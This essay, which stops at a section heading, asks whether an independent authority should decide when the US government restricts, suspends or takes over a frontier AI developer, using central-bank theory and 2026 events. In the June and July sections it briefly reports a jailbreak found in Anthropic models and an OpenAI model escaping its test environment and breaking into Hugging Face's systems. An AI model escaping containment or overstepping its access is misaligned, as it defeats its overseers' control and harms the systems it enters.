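# Should an independent authority decide when the state steps in at an AI developer?

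## What stepping in at an AI developer means, and who decides now

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of them built a system too dangerous to leave under its control, a government might have to restrict the company, suspend the system or take the company over. Officials can announce in advance that they would do this, but the announcement will change a company's behaviour only if the company believes it. Politicians have faced the same problem with inflation and failing banks, and many countries responded by giving the decision to a public body that elected officials do not direct. Whether this would suit AI depends partly on what a state can do to an AI developer and who decides today.

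### From reporting to ownership

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead in the United States. It adds that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A model is at the frontier if it matches or beats the best models of the day, so a company can drop out of the group if it stops improving its models. Anyone drafting a law has to decide how to account for such changes.

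Stepping in means that a state body restricts, suspends or takes over the running of a developer or its models. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that should prompt such a measure. Examples are a certain score on a test of hacking ability and a model's escape from its developer's test environment. Escalation is the move from a milder measure to a stronger one.

The mildest measure is compulsory reporting, which restricts a developer very little but lets officials find out whether stronger measures are needed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models above a set amount of computing power to report the training and their safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

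Stepping in can also mean limiting a model's release. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected, calling the limit a temporary step that should not become the long-term default.

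A government can also suspend a model that people are already using. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for everyone after the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order's legal basis as novel and uncertain.

No American government has yet put outside managers in charge of a frontier developer, but the federal government has done so at other companies of comparable importance. In September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market, and replaced their chief executives. The agency presented the arrangement as temporary, but it was still in force more than fifteen years later.

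Public ownership is formally the strongest measure, but it does not always bring control. The Treasury owned about 60 percent of General Motors after the 2009 rescue, and sold its last shares in 2013. When the federal government took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to stay off the board, which left it with less say over Intel than the housing agency had over Fannie Mae. To somebody worried about a dangerous model, the power to give orders to the staff and switch off the machines matters more than ownership.

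The milder measures need little preparation. A letter from an official can get a model withdrawn within a day or two. Running an AI company requires people who understand its models, money to pay its staff and some legal form for the takeover. It is also much harder to undo, because researchers who dislike their new managers can leave, and the government cannot make them return if it later gives the company back.

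### Who decides in the United States

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute for stepping in at an AI developer. The administration instead has a voluntary review scheme, some export law that it has stretched to cover such cases, and the influence of a president whom no AI company wants as an enemy.

The review scheme grew out of looser arrangements. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Later that month the White House prepared an executive order on the subject, invited AI executives to the signing, and then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly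 identical text on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes two notable changes. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, where the May draft gave it up to 90 and some industry officials wanted 14. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials from the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security develop a classified set of tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer with such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days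 before giving it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government helps to choose these partners. The 30-day period comes before the partners get the model, though press reports often describe it as coming before public release.

All of this is optional for the developer. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. Trump could hardly have made the scheme compulsory because, as Just Security points out, the order invokes no statute, and a compulsory scheme would need either an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

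By the definitions above, the order contains no trigger for stepping in. It sets a threshold for examining a model but provides for no action if the government dislikes what it finds. The tests behind the threshold are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA director applied it evenly. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. And the president can remove the director at will, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025.

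In practice the administration has gone well beyond the order. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July it was choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had until then decided themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but Axios had reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

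The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. It argues that the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these are the powers of a licensing office even if the order calls participation voluntary. The best evidence for this is the sequence of events. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, his Commerce Department forced two models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI accepted a limit it openly disliked. The argument is weaker on OpenAI's motive. The center is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind, which is likely, but it cites no statement from anyone at OpenAI saying so.

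"Licensing" may even be too kind a word. A licensing law would normally give a company a published standard, a deadline for the answer and a refusal that it could challenge in court. An informal request comes with none of these. When the Commerce Department acted in June it had no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained at the time. The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August, but had still not published them when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October, so that outsiders did not know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the center's article, so the two pieces count as one critic.)

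In the autumn the White House added to these arrangements without making new law. On 29 September the heads of the largest technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it morally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also promised a board to oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it. Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

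Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the term he had just ordered federal agencies to use for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to the American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. According to the announcement, it will coordinate policy and consult everyone from religious groups to the AI companies, while keeping America ahead in the technology. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because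 he says China would gain, so the people who would advise him to suspend a model are also responsible for keeping America ahead.

This arrangement is very unlike a central bank, because its standards are secret or missing and everyone with authority ultimately answers to the president.

### What a central bank and a deposit insurer do

A central bank manages a country's money. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When the bank raises the rate, borrowing costs more, people and companies spend less, and prices rise more slowly. It also lends to commercial banks during financial panics. In the United States, the central bank is the Federal Reserve, and a committee with twelve voting members sets the rate. The law requires the committee to aim chiefly for stable prices and maximum employment, but neither Congress, which set those goals, nor the president votes on the rate.

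A deposit insurer repays depositors when their bank fails. The American one is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Congress created in 1933 after thousands of banks had collapsed. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the banks fund it through premiums. Its handling of the failed bank is the part of its work that matters most for AI. The authority that chartered the bank closes it and names the FDIC as receiver, which gives the FDIC legal control of the bank in order to sell it or wind it up. Taking over a private company in this way is routine for the FDIC. It often has a buyer ready, and the branches open under a new name on Monday morning.

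Here, an independent authority means a public body whose decisions elected officials cannot direct and whose heads they cannot freely dismiss. The heads may serve long fixed terms or have for-cause protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons such as misconduct. The body may also have its own income, so that nobody can weaken it by cutting its budget. Judges can still review what it does, and the legislature can rewrite its powers. Elected officials can also override it in various ways, where an override is any act that undoes, blocks or bypasses the authority's decision. Independence makes an override slower and more embarrassing, and so less likely. An authority can be independent of politicians and still see the world as the companies do.

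### The proposal and what it has to show

In rough outline, the proposal for AI would have Congress write a set of triggers and a range of measures into law and create an independent authority to apply them. The authority would decide whether a frontier developer has met a trigger and which measure follows. The president would still nominate the authority's heads and Congress could still amend the statute, but neither would decide individual cases.

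The argument for doing this needs three claims to hold.

1. Elected officials have a commitment problem with AI developers: a course that they sincerely announce today may no longer suit them when the time comes. They might fail to act although the trigger has been met, which is forbearance, because the company is popular, rich or useful against China. Or they might act for political or material gain although it has not been met, which is opportunistic seizure. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family has invested. If officials would keep their word anyway, there is nothing to fix.
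2. Delegation reduces the problem. This could be false even if officials are unreliable, since an authority that they can bully, starve or abolish may be no more believable than they are.
3. The gain is worth the cost in accountability. Voters cannot remove the heads of an independent authority, and a decision to shut down a frontier developer could affect the economy, the armed forces and very many people who use its models. Somebody might accept both of the other claims and still want a politician to answer for that.

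Hardly anyone has written on this exact question. The American debate of 2026 has mostly been about whether the president has the power to restrict models and who should check him. Even the Center for American Progress, despite its alarm, does not ask for a body shielded from the president. It asks Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The case for an independent AI authority therefore has to rest on decades of research on independent central banks and the long record of bank failures, along with political theory and the American events and proposals of 2026. No independent authority has ever stepped in at a frontier developer, so the value of the evidence from banking depends on how closely an AI company resembles a bank and a dangerous model resembles a bout of inflation.

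## Why a promise to step in may not be believed

Governments sometimes break promises because a minister lies, loses an election or learns something new. The commitment problem can arise even when a government is honest, well informed and steady in its aims.

### Houses on a flood plain

The standard account is in Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But once there is a town on the plain, letting it flood is worse than paying for a levee, so the government will pay. People can foresee this, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

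Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The announcement lacks credibility, which is the degree to which others expect the government to do what it announced. A government can gain credibility through a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible to go back on the announcement. A law against building on the flood plain is an example.

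The formal version has two periods. The government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, private people choose x₁ now and x₂ later, and the welfare of society, S, depends on all four. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already history, so a government looking for the best π₂ takes it as given. It therefore leaves out of its calculation the term

∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

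The first factor measures how strongly people's earlier choices respond to the policy they expect. The bracket measures how much those choices matter to society, both directly and through what people do later. If either is zero, choosing the best policy at each point in time is also the best plan, so there is no commitment problem.

Even a well-meaning government can face this problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker takes the whole future into account, and that the argument for rules does not assume officials are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that this was surprising because people have always complained about greedy rulers, yet the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. The best-known application is to inflation, where a government that has promised stable prices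 is tempted to let them rise.

In the AI case, the early private choice is how much a frontier developer spends on testing, security and keeping its models contained. The later policy is whether the government suspends a model or leaves it running. A government threatens suspension mainly to influence how much the developer spends on these precautions. But by the time a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer has spent its money on something else, hospitals and banks may be using the model, and suspending it does immediate harm.

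### Two promises, and two ways to break them

In the flood plain example, the government fails to carry out a threat. The equivalent for AI is forbearance, as when regulators let failing banks stay open. Kydland and Prescott also give an example of the reverse, in which the government would break a promise to leave companies alone. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, some Americans wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. They argued correctly that this could not affect decisions the companies had already made, but a company that expects another such tax will look for less oil. The equivalent for AI is opportunistic seizure.

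The two failures need opposite remedies, and each remedy can make the other failure worse. Forbearance becomes harder if, for example, a trigger obliges a regulator to act. Preventing seizure requires limits on action, such as narrow powers, a duty to show evidence and a hearing before a judge. A president who can withdraw any model by letter has no excuse for being slow, but he can also use that power against a company he dislikes. A full hearing before every order would protect the company but might leave a dangerous model running for months.

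Most of what economists know about preventing seizure comes from studying utilities. A telephone or power company cannot move its network once it has built it, and nearly all its customers are also voters. A government can therefore hold prices so low that the company covers its running costs but never recovers its investment. Investors who foresee this don't invest. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that quite different procedures could work as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, utilities did not attract long-term investment. Some countries could secure such investment only through rigid rules, and in others state ownership might be the only feasible arrangement.

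Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992) gives examples of such restraints. Chile wrote a detailed electricity law before it sold the companies, so that buyers could see how the rules worked in practice. Jamaica put the limits on its regulator into the telephone company's licence, which, like a contract, the government cannot change alone. Argentina, by contrast, left its government wide discretion when it sold its telephone network, and only three outside investors wanted to take the network over.

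Spiller argues that an independent agency may protect investors from politicians, but that a runaway agency can also bankrupt a company against the government's wishes. He concludes that independence with a vague mandate gives little protection. An AI regulator told to "prevent catastrophic risk" would have a very vague mandate. But Spiller concedes that tight rules make it harder for a regulator to adapt to new technology, which is a bigger problem for AI because it changes faster than telephones did.

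An AI developer is also less exposed to seizure than a power company. It can resell its chips, its customers are spread over the world, and its researchers can resign. Somebody who fears AI may not mind if the risk of seizure scares off some investment. The stronger reason to care about seizure is that it affects how carefully the developer behaves.

### An illustration with numbers

The numbers here are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose that an official suspends a model if

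w × p × L + B > C

Here p is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe if it keeps running, and L is the cost of that catastrophe. The weight w is how much the official cares about harm that falls after the next election, and in this example all the harm falls then. B is the official's private political gain from acting, and C is the immediate cost of suspension, such as angering customers and losing ground to China. L, B and C could be measured in billions of dollars.

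Suppose p = 2%, L = 1000 and C = 15. An official with w = 0.5 and B = 0 values suspension at 0.5 × 0.02 × 1000 = 10, which is less than 15, and does nothing. A decider with w = 1 and B = 0 values it at 20 and suspends the model. Now suppose the model is ten times safer, with p = 0.2%, but the official with w = 0.5 would gain politically from hurting the company, so B = 18. The official now values suspension at 1 + 18 = 19 and suspends the model, even though the decider with w = 1 would value suspension at only 2 and leave the model alone.

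The developer moves before any of them. Suspension would cost it 30, and it can spend 8 on precautions that cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%.

| Decider | Without precautions | With precautions | Developer's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, B = 0 | 10 against 15: no suspension | 1 against 15: no suspension | Spend nothing and keep running |
| w = 1, B = 0 | 20 against 15: suspension | 2 against 15: no suspension | Spend 8 to avoid losing 30 |
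| w = 0.5, B = 18 | 28 against 15: suspension | 19 against 15: suspension | Spend nothing and lose 30 |

Although the forbearing official and the opportunist have opposite faults, the developer skips the precautions under both, because taking them would not change what happens to it. If a careless developer expects suspension with probability q and a careful one with probability r, precautions are worthwhile only when 30 × (q − r) is more than 8, which means q must exceed r by more than about 27 percentage points. Making the industry more afraid of suspension does not help by itself, since it can raise r as much as q.

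Short-sighted politicians are only part of the problem, so a patient decider does not fully solve it. If C rises to 25, even the decider with w = 1 leaves the model running, because the expected harm of 20 is less than C. The developer foresees this and takes no precautions. A threat that the developer believed would have been much better. The developer would have spent 8 on precautions, leaving an expected harm of 2 instead of 20, and nobody would have had to suspend anything. This is the same problem as on the flood plain. Solving it takes either a rule that forces the decider to act against its own judgement on the day or a decider who weighs catastrophe more heavily than the public does.

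### March: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The events of 2026 offer some evidence on whether American officials have these faults. The first case began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

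According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating it as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

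Anthropic refused. On the 27th, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

Judge Rita Lin paused the measures later that month. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In court, the Justice Department also described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had. It said contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

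On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. The entire official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures were already in force. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Just after the ban, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and telling it that a deal was "very close".

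But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which Hegseth had made under a different statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, denied that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is the kind of risk the statute covers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had already sided with the government, arguing that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

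This is the nearest American case to opportunistic seizure, though the government took nothing over. An army may choose its suppliers, as Lin herself said. Banning contractors from unrelated business with the company went well beyond that and had nothing to do with any finding that Claude was too dangerous to be on the market. The courts restrained the government only in part. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military supply during a war. A developer that counts on judges to protect it from seizure should expect them to defer most when officials invoke national security.

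### June and July: a shutdown, then monitoring

The second case did concern a possible danger. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic saw no way to comply short of a complete shutdown, so it took both models offline. The complete shutdown lasted 18 days, until Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June.

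Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said the problem was limited, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's finding. Rasser treats Amazon as a competitor, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic, so its motives are less clear than he suggests. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government such a power. Officials may have been right about the danger, but they acted on a private tip and imposed the most severe measure available.

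In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 23 July, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident, and *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Two weeks later, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), the White House was working out confidential safety measures with the companies, and lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". Nothing like the June letter to Anthropic became public. In late August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative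 Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, was still trying to get rules on containing models into a pending bill.

The government's response in July looks like forbearance, but the evidence for that is thin. It had set no trigger for stepping in, so it did not ignore one. OpenAI may have dealt with the escape so thoroughly that suspension would have added nothing. The confidential measures may have been tough, although a punishment that other developers cannot see does little to change their expectations.

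### Reluctant, overeager or erratic?

Each description fits part of the record. Trump's stated policy is reluctance to step in. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he defended it in September, after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. The March measures were overeager. In June, a reported weakness led to two models being withdrawn within a day, while an actual break-in in July led to monitoring.

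Hostility to Anthropic would explain much of this, and Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect it. But favouritism cannot explain everything, because in late June the same administration also made OpenAI limit its new model to approved customers. The incidents differed too, since Fable 5 was in public use while OpenAI's model was still in testing. The officials in July may also simply have learned from the trouble in June. With only three cases and so much of the evidence secret, "erratic" is a tentative description, though the best available.

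An erratic government gives a developer nearly as little reason to be careful as an opportunistic one. Suppose a company expects a 30 percent chance of suspension if it is careless and 20 percent if it is careful. In the illustration, precautions would then cost 8 and save an expected 3, so the company may see good relations with the cabinet as a better investment. Rasser says that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number", and he wants Congress to create a security review agency with some protection from politics.

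On forbearance, the 2026 record largely shows a missing policy rather than a broken promise, since nobody had promised to suspend a model that escaped. That explanation is less convincing on restraint, because the Commerce Department's letter came so soon after Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing. A lawyer can reconcile the two, since the department relied on export law and the disclaimer covered only the voluntary review scheme, but this would do little to reassure a developer. The record therefore supports the premise of the case for delegation better when officials overreach or act unpredictably than when they shrink from acting.

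### What if voters want AI to slow down?

The argument about forbearance assumes that suspending a model is unpopular. Americans have told pollsters for years that they would like AI to develop more slowly. In a July 2023 YouGov survey of voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. If this preference wins votes for an official who suspends a model, it adds to B.

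A moderate political gain, B, would be useful. In the illustration, if B is between 5 and 14, the short-sighted official makes the same decisions as the decider with w = 1, suspending the risky model and leaving the safe one alone, so the developer buys its precautions. Elections could therefore, in principle, correct forbearance without a new authority.

Voters may not reward an official for stepping in. Wanting AI in general to slow down is different from wanting the government to switch off the program you use at work. People who lose access know at once whom to blame, while nobody can point to a catastrophe that did not happen. Trump defended his hands-off policy in September, six weeks before the midterm elections, so he evidently did not think the issue would hurt him enough to change course. Voters who dislike AI companies may also reward an official for suspending a safe model as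 readily as a dangerous one. Once B passes 14 in the illustration, the reward meant to overcome officials' reluctance to act becomes a motive for seizure. Public opinion weakens the claim that elected officials will always hold back, but it does not make their decisions depend on how dangerous a model is.

### When nothing needs committing, and other reasons to delegate

Some dangers are so plain that any official would act. With C at 15, the official with w = 0.5 suspends the model once p exceeds 3 percent, and the decider with w = 1 does so once p exceeds 1.5 percent, so they disagree only when p is between those figures. If a model were about to cause a disaster next week, before any election, both would act at the same threshold.

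Kydland and Prescott's formula implies that the government need not make its threat believable in two further cases: if the developer would buy the precautions anyway, to keep its customers or avoid lawsuits, or if the precautions would not reduce the risk. Reputation can also make the threat more believable, because the government deals with the same few developers again and again, and backing down once weakens its next threat. But an official with two years left in office would face few of the consequences of backing down.

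Delegation may also solve a different problem, the official's lack of information. Suppose he believes that p is 1 percent when it is really 2. Even with w = 1, he would leave the model running, at 10 against 15. A competent advisory panel would be enough to solve this problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by Rasser's count has about 30 staff and has done more than 40 evaluations, could supply one. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Experts under that kind of supervision can still inform a president, but they cannot assure a developer that a finding will stand when the president dislikes it.

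Politicians also delegate so that somebody else takes the blame. In the illustration, this lowers C for the official. If 6 of the 15 is anger that would be directed at the authority instead, he now compares 10 with 9 and prefers to have the model suspended. That could reduce forbearance without binding anyone. A politician who wants commitment gives up the power to overrule the authority, while one who wants to avoid blame has every reason to keep that power and use it quietly.

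A government may also set up an independent authority to bind its successors. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) studied why independent regulators, rare in Europe in the early 1980s, had spread across the continent by the end of the century. He found that governments created them partly to make their commitments believable when they privatised utilities, and partly because they feared that later governments would undo their policies. The second motive is closer to the American argument about AI. Kydland and Prescott's government wants to limit its own discretion, whereas the critics of 2026 mostly want Congress to limit the president's. He has not asked for this and would have good reason to resist it.

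## Central bank independence: the theory and the record

Economists mainly studied inflation when they worked out how delegating a decision might solve time inconsistency. They have since tested the idea on dozens of countries, which makes the central bank the best-documented precedent for an independent AI authority.

### Why inflation ends up too high

The standard model is in Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, which builds on an example of Kydland and Prescott's. Workers and companies agree on wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. The government then chooses actual inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheap, companies hire more and output rises above its normal level. Barro and Gordon wrote this in terms of unemployment, but a common textbook version uses the output gap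 y, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level:

y = b × (π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the effect of a surprise on output. The government tries to minimise the loss

½ × [π² + a × (y − k)²]

The weight a is how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation, and k is how far above normal it would like output to be. A policymaker can have a positive k without being self-interested. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker has the same preferences as the public, and k is positive because taxes and unemployment benefits leave employment below its efficient level.

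By the time the government chooses π, wages are settled and πᵉ is a fixed number. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

π = a × b × (k − y)

The public can do this calculation too, so it expects exactly the inflation that the government will choose. The surprise is then zero, output is at its normal level, and

π = a × b × k

Suppose a = 1, b = 1 and k = 4. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of ½ × 16 = 8. If people expected zero inflation but the government were still free to act, it would let inflation rise to 2 percent, gain 2 points of output and cut its loss to 4. People can see this temptation, so they don't expect zero inflation. They expect 4 percent and get it, output does not rise, and the loss is 16, twice what it would be if the government could bind itself.

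In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon found that a government's fear of losing its credibility can produce a result between these two, though generally not the ideal one.

So far, none of this requires an independent central bank. Barro and Gordon saw their result as an argument for a rule. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) says that a country with such a rule would need only "a technical institute" to apply it.

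### The conservative central banker

A fixed rule works badly when something unexpected happens, such as a jump in oil prices after workers and firms have signed wage contracts. Somebody then has to decide how much of the damage to accept as lost output and how much as higher prices. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed leaving that decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Economists call such a person a "conservative" central banker, regardless of party.

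In the model, the banker puts a weight a′ on output that is smaller than society's weight a. Average inflation falls in proportion, but the banker also does less to cushion shocks to output, because cushioning means accepting some inflation. With b = 1, the banker leaves a share 1/(1 + a′) of a shock in place. The table keeps the earlier numbers and adds a shock that raises or lowers output by 3 points with equal probability.

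| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 4 | −1.5 | 18.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −2.4 | 11.56 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 12.5 |

The fanatic in the last row eliminates inflation but still does worse than the moderate conservative. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but finite. A banker with society's preferences responds best to shocks, so a slightly tougher one handles them almost as well and already reduces the inflation bias. At the other extreme, the bias is nearly zero, and a slightly softer banker handles shocks much better.

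### Goals, instruments and contracts

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose what to aim for, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue a goal, normally by setting interest rates. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, since its goal was set in an agreement with the government. The Federal Reserve had both to a considerable degree, because its legal mandate is so vague.

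Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, adds that a conservative central banker who may choose her own measure of success will choose inflation alone, however much the public cares about unemployment. This extends Rogoff's argument that society gains by appointing someone tougher on inflation than itself, because that person would in turn gain by handing over to someone tougher still.

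For an AI authority, goal independence would mean deciding which dangers justify stepping in and how large they must be. Instrument independence would mean deciding whether a model meets a trigger that Congress has written, and which measure to use. By Walsh's argument, an authority that wrote its own triggers would tend to neglect everything except catastrophe. But writing good triggers is hard. Richardson warns in *Political Foundations of Central Bank Independence* that the best mandate for a central bank may be complicated, change with the economy, or be unknown. Congress gave the Federal Reserve a goal in 1946 and had to clarify it in 1977.

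Walsh also found a way to avoid Rogoff's trade-off. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), he proposed appointing somebody who shares society's preferences and cutting that person's reward for every point of inflation. A penalty of a × b × k per point exactly cancels the temptation to inflate without distorting the response to shocks. With the penalty of 4 in the example above, average inflation is zero, output falls by only 1.5 after a bad shock, and society's average loss is 10.25, which is lower than in any row of the table. An inflation target below the rate society wants can have the same effect, according to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*.

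A government too weak to promise low inflation may also be too weak to enforce a contract. Walsh answers that institutions are harder to change than policies, especially when a change requires a supermajority or a public announcement. He also suggests a cruder version, in which the government dismisses any central banker who lets inflation rise above a set level. This threat is believable even if the government secretly welcomes the inflation, because other candidates for the job are available.

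New Zealand came closest to trying this. Its Reserve Bank Act, passed in 1989 with the support of both main parties, made price stability the bank's sole objective. The governor and the finance minister publicly agreed on a target of 0 to 2 percent inflation, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters and livestock disease. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target and could lose the job for missing it.

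Inflation came down, but the law did not convince people at once. Walsh reports that expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen. One test found no credibility until mid-1992, when inflation had been inside the target range for more than six months. Another study, however, found that the public's expectations moved closer to the bank's own forecasts after the Act. By 1995 the bank expected consumer prices to rise by more than 3 percent, but argued that "underlying" inflation, by its own estimate, would peak at 1.9 percent. A regulator with a numerical target has an interest in how people calculate the result, and the same would be true of a score on an AI safety test.

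### A delegate who fears catastrophe more

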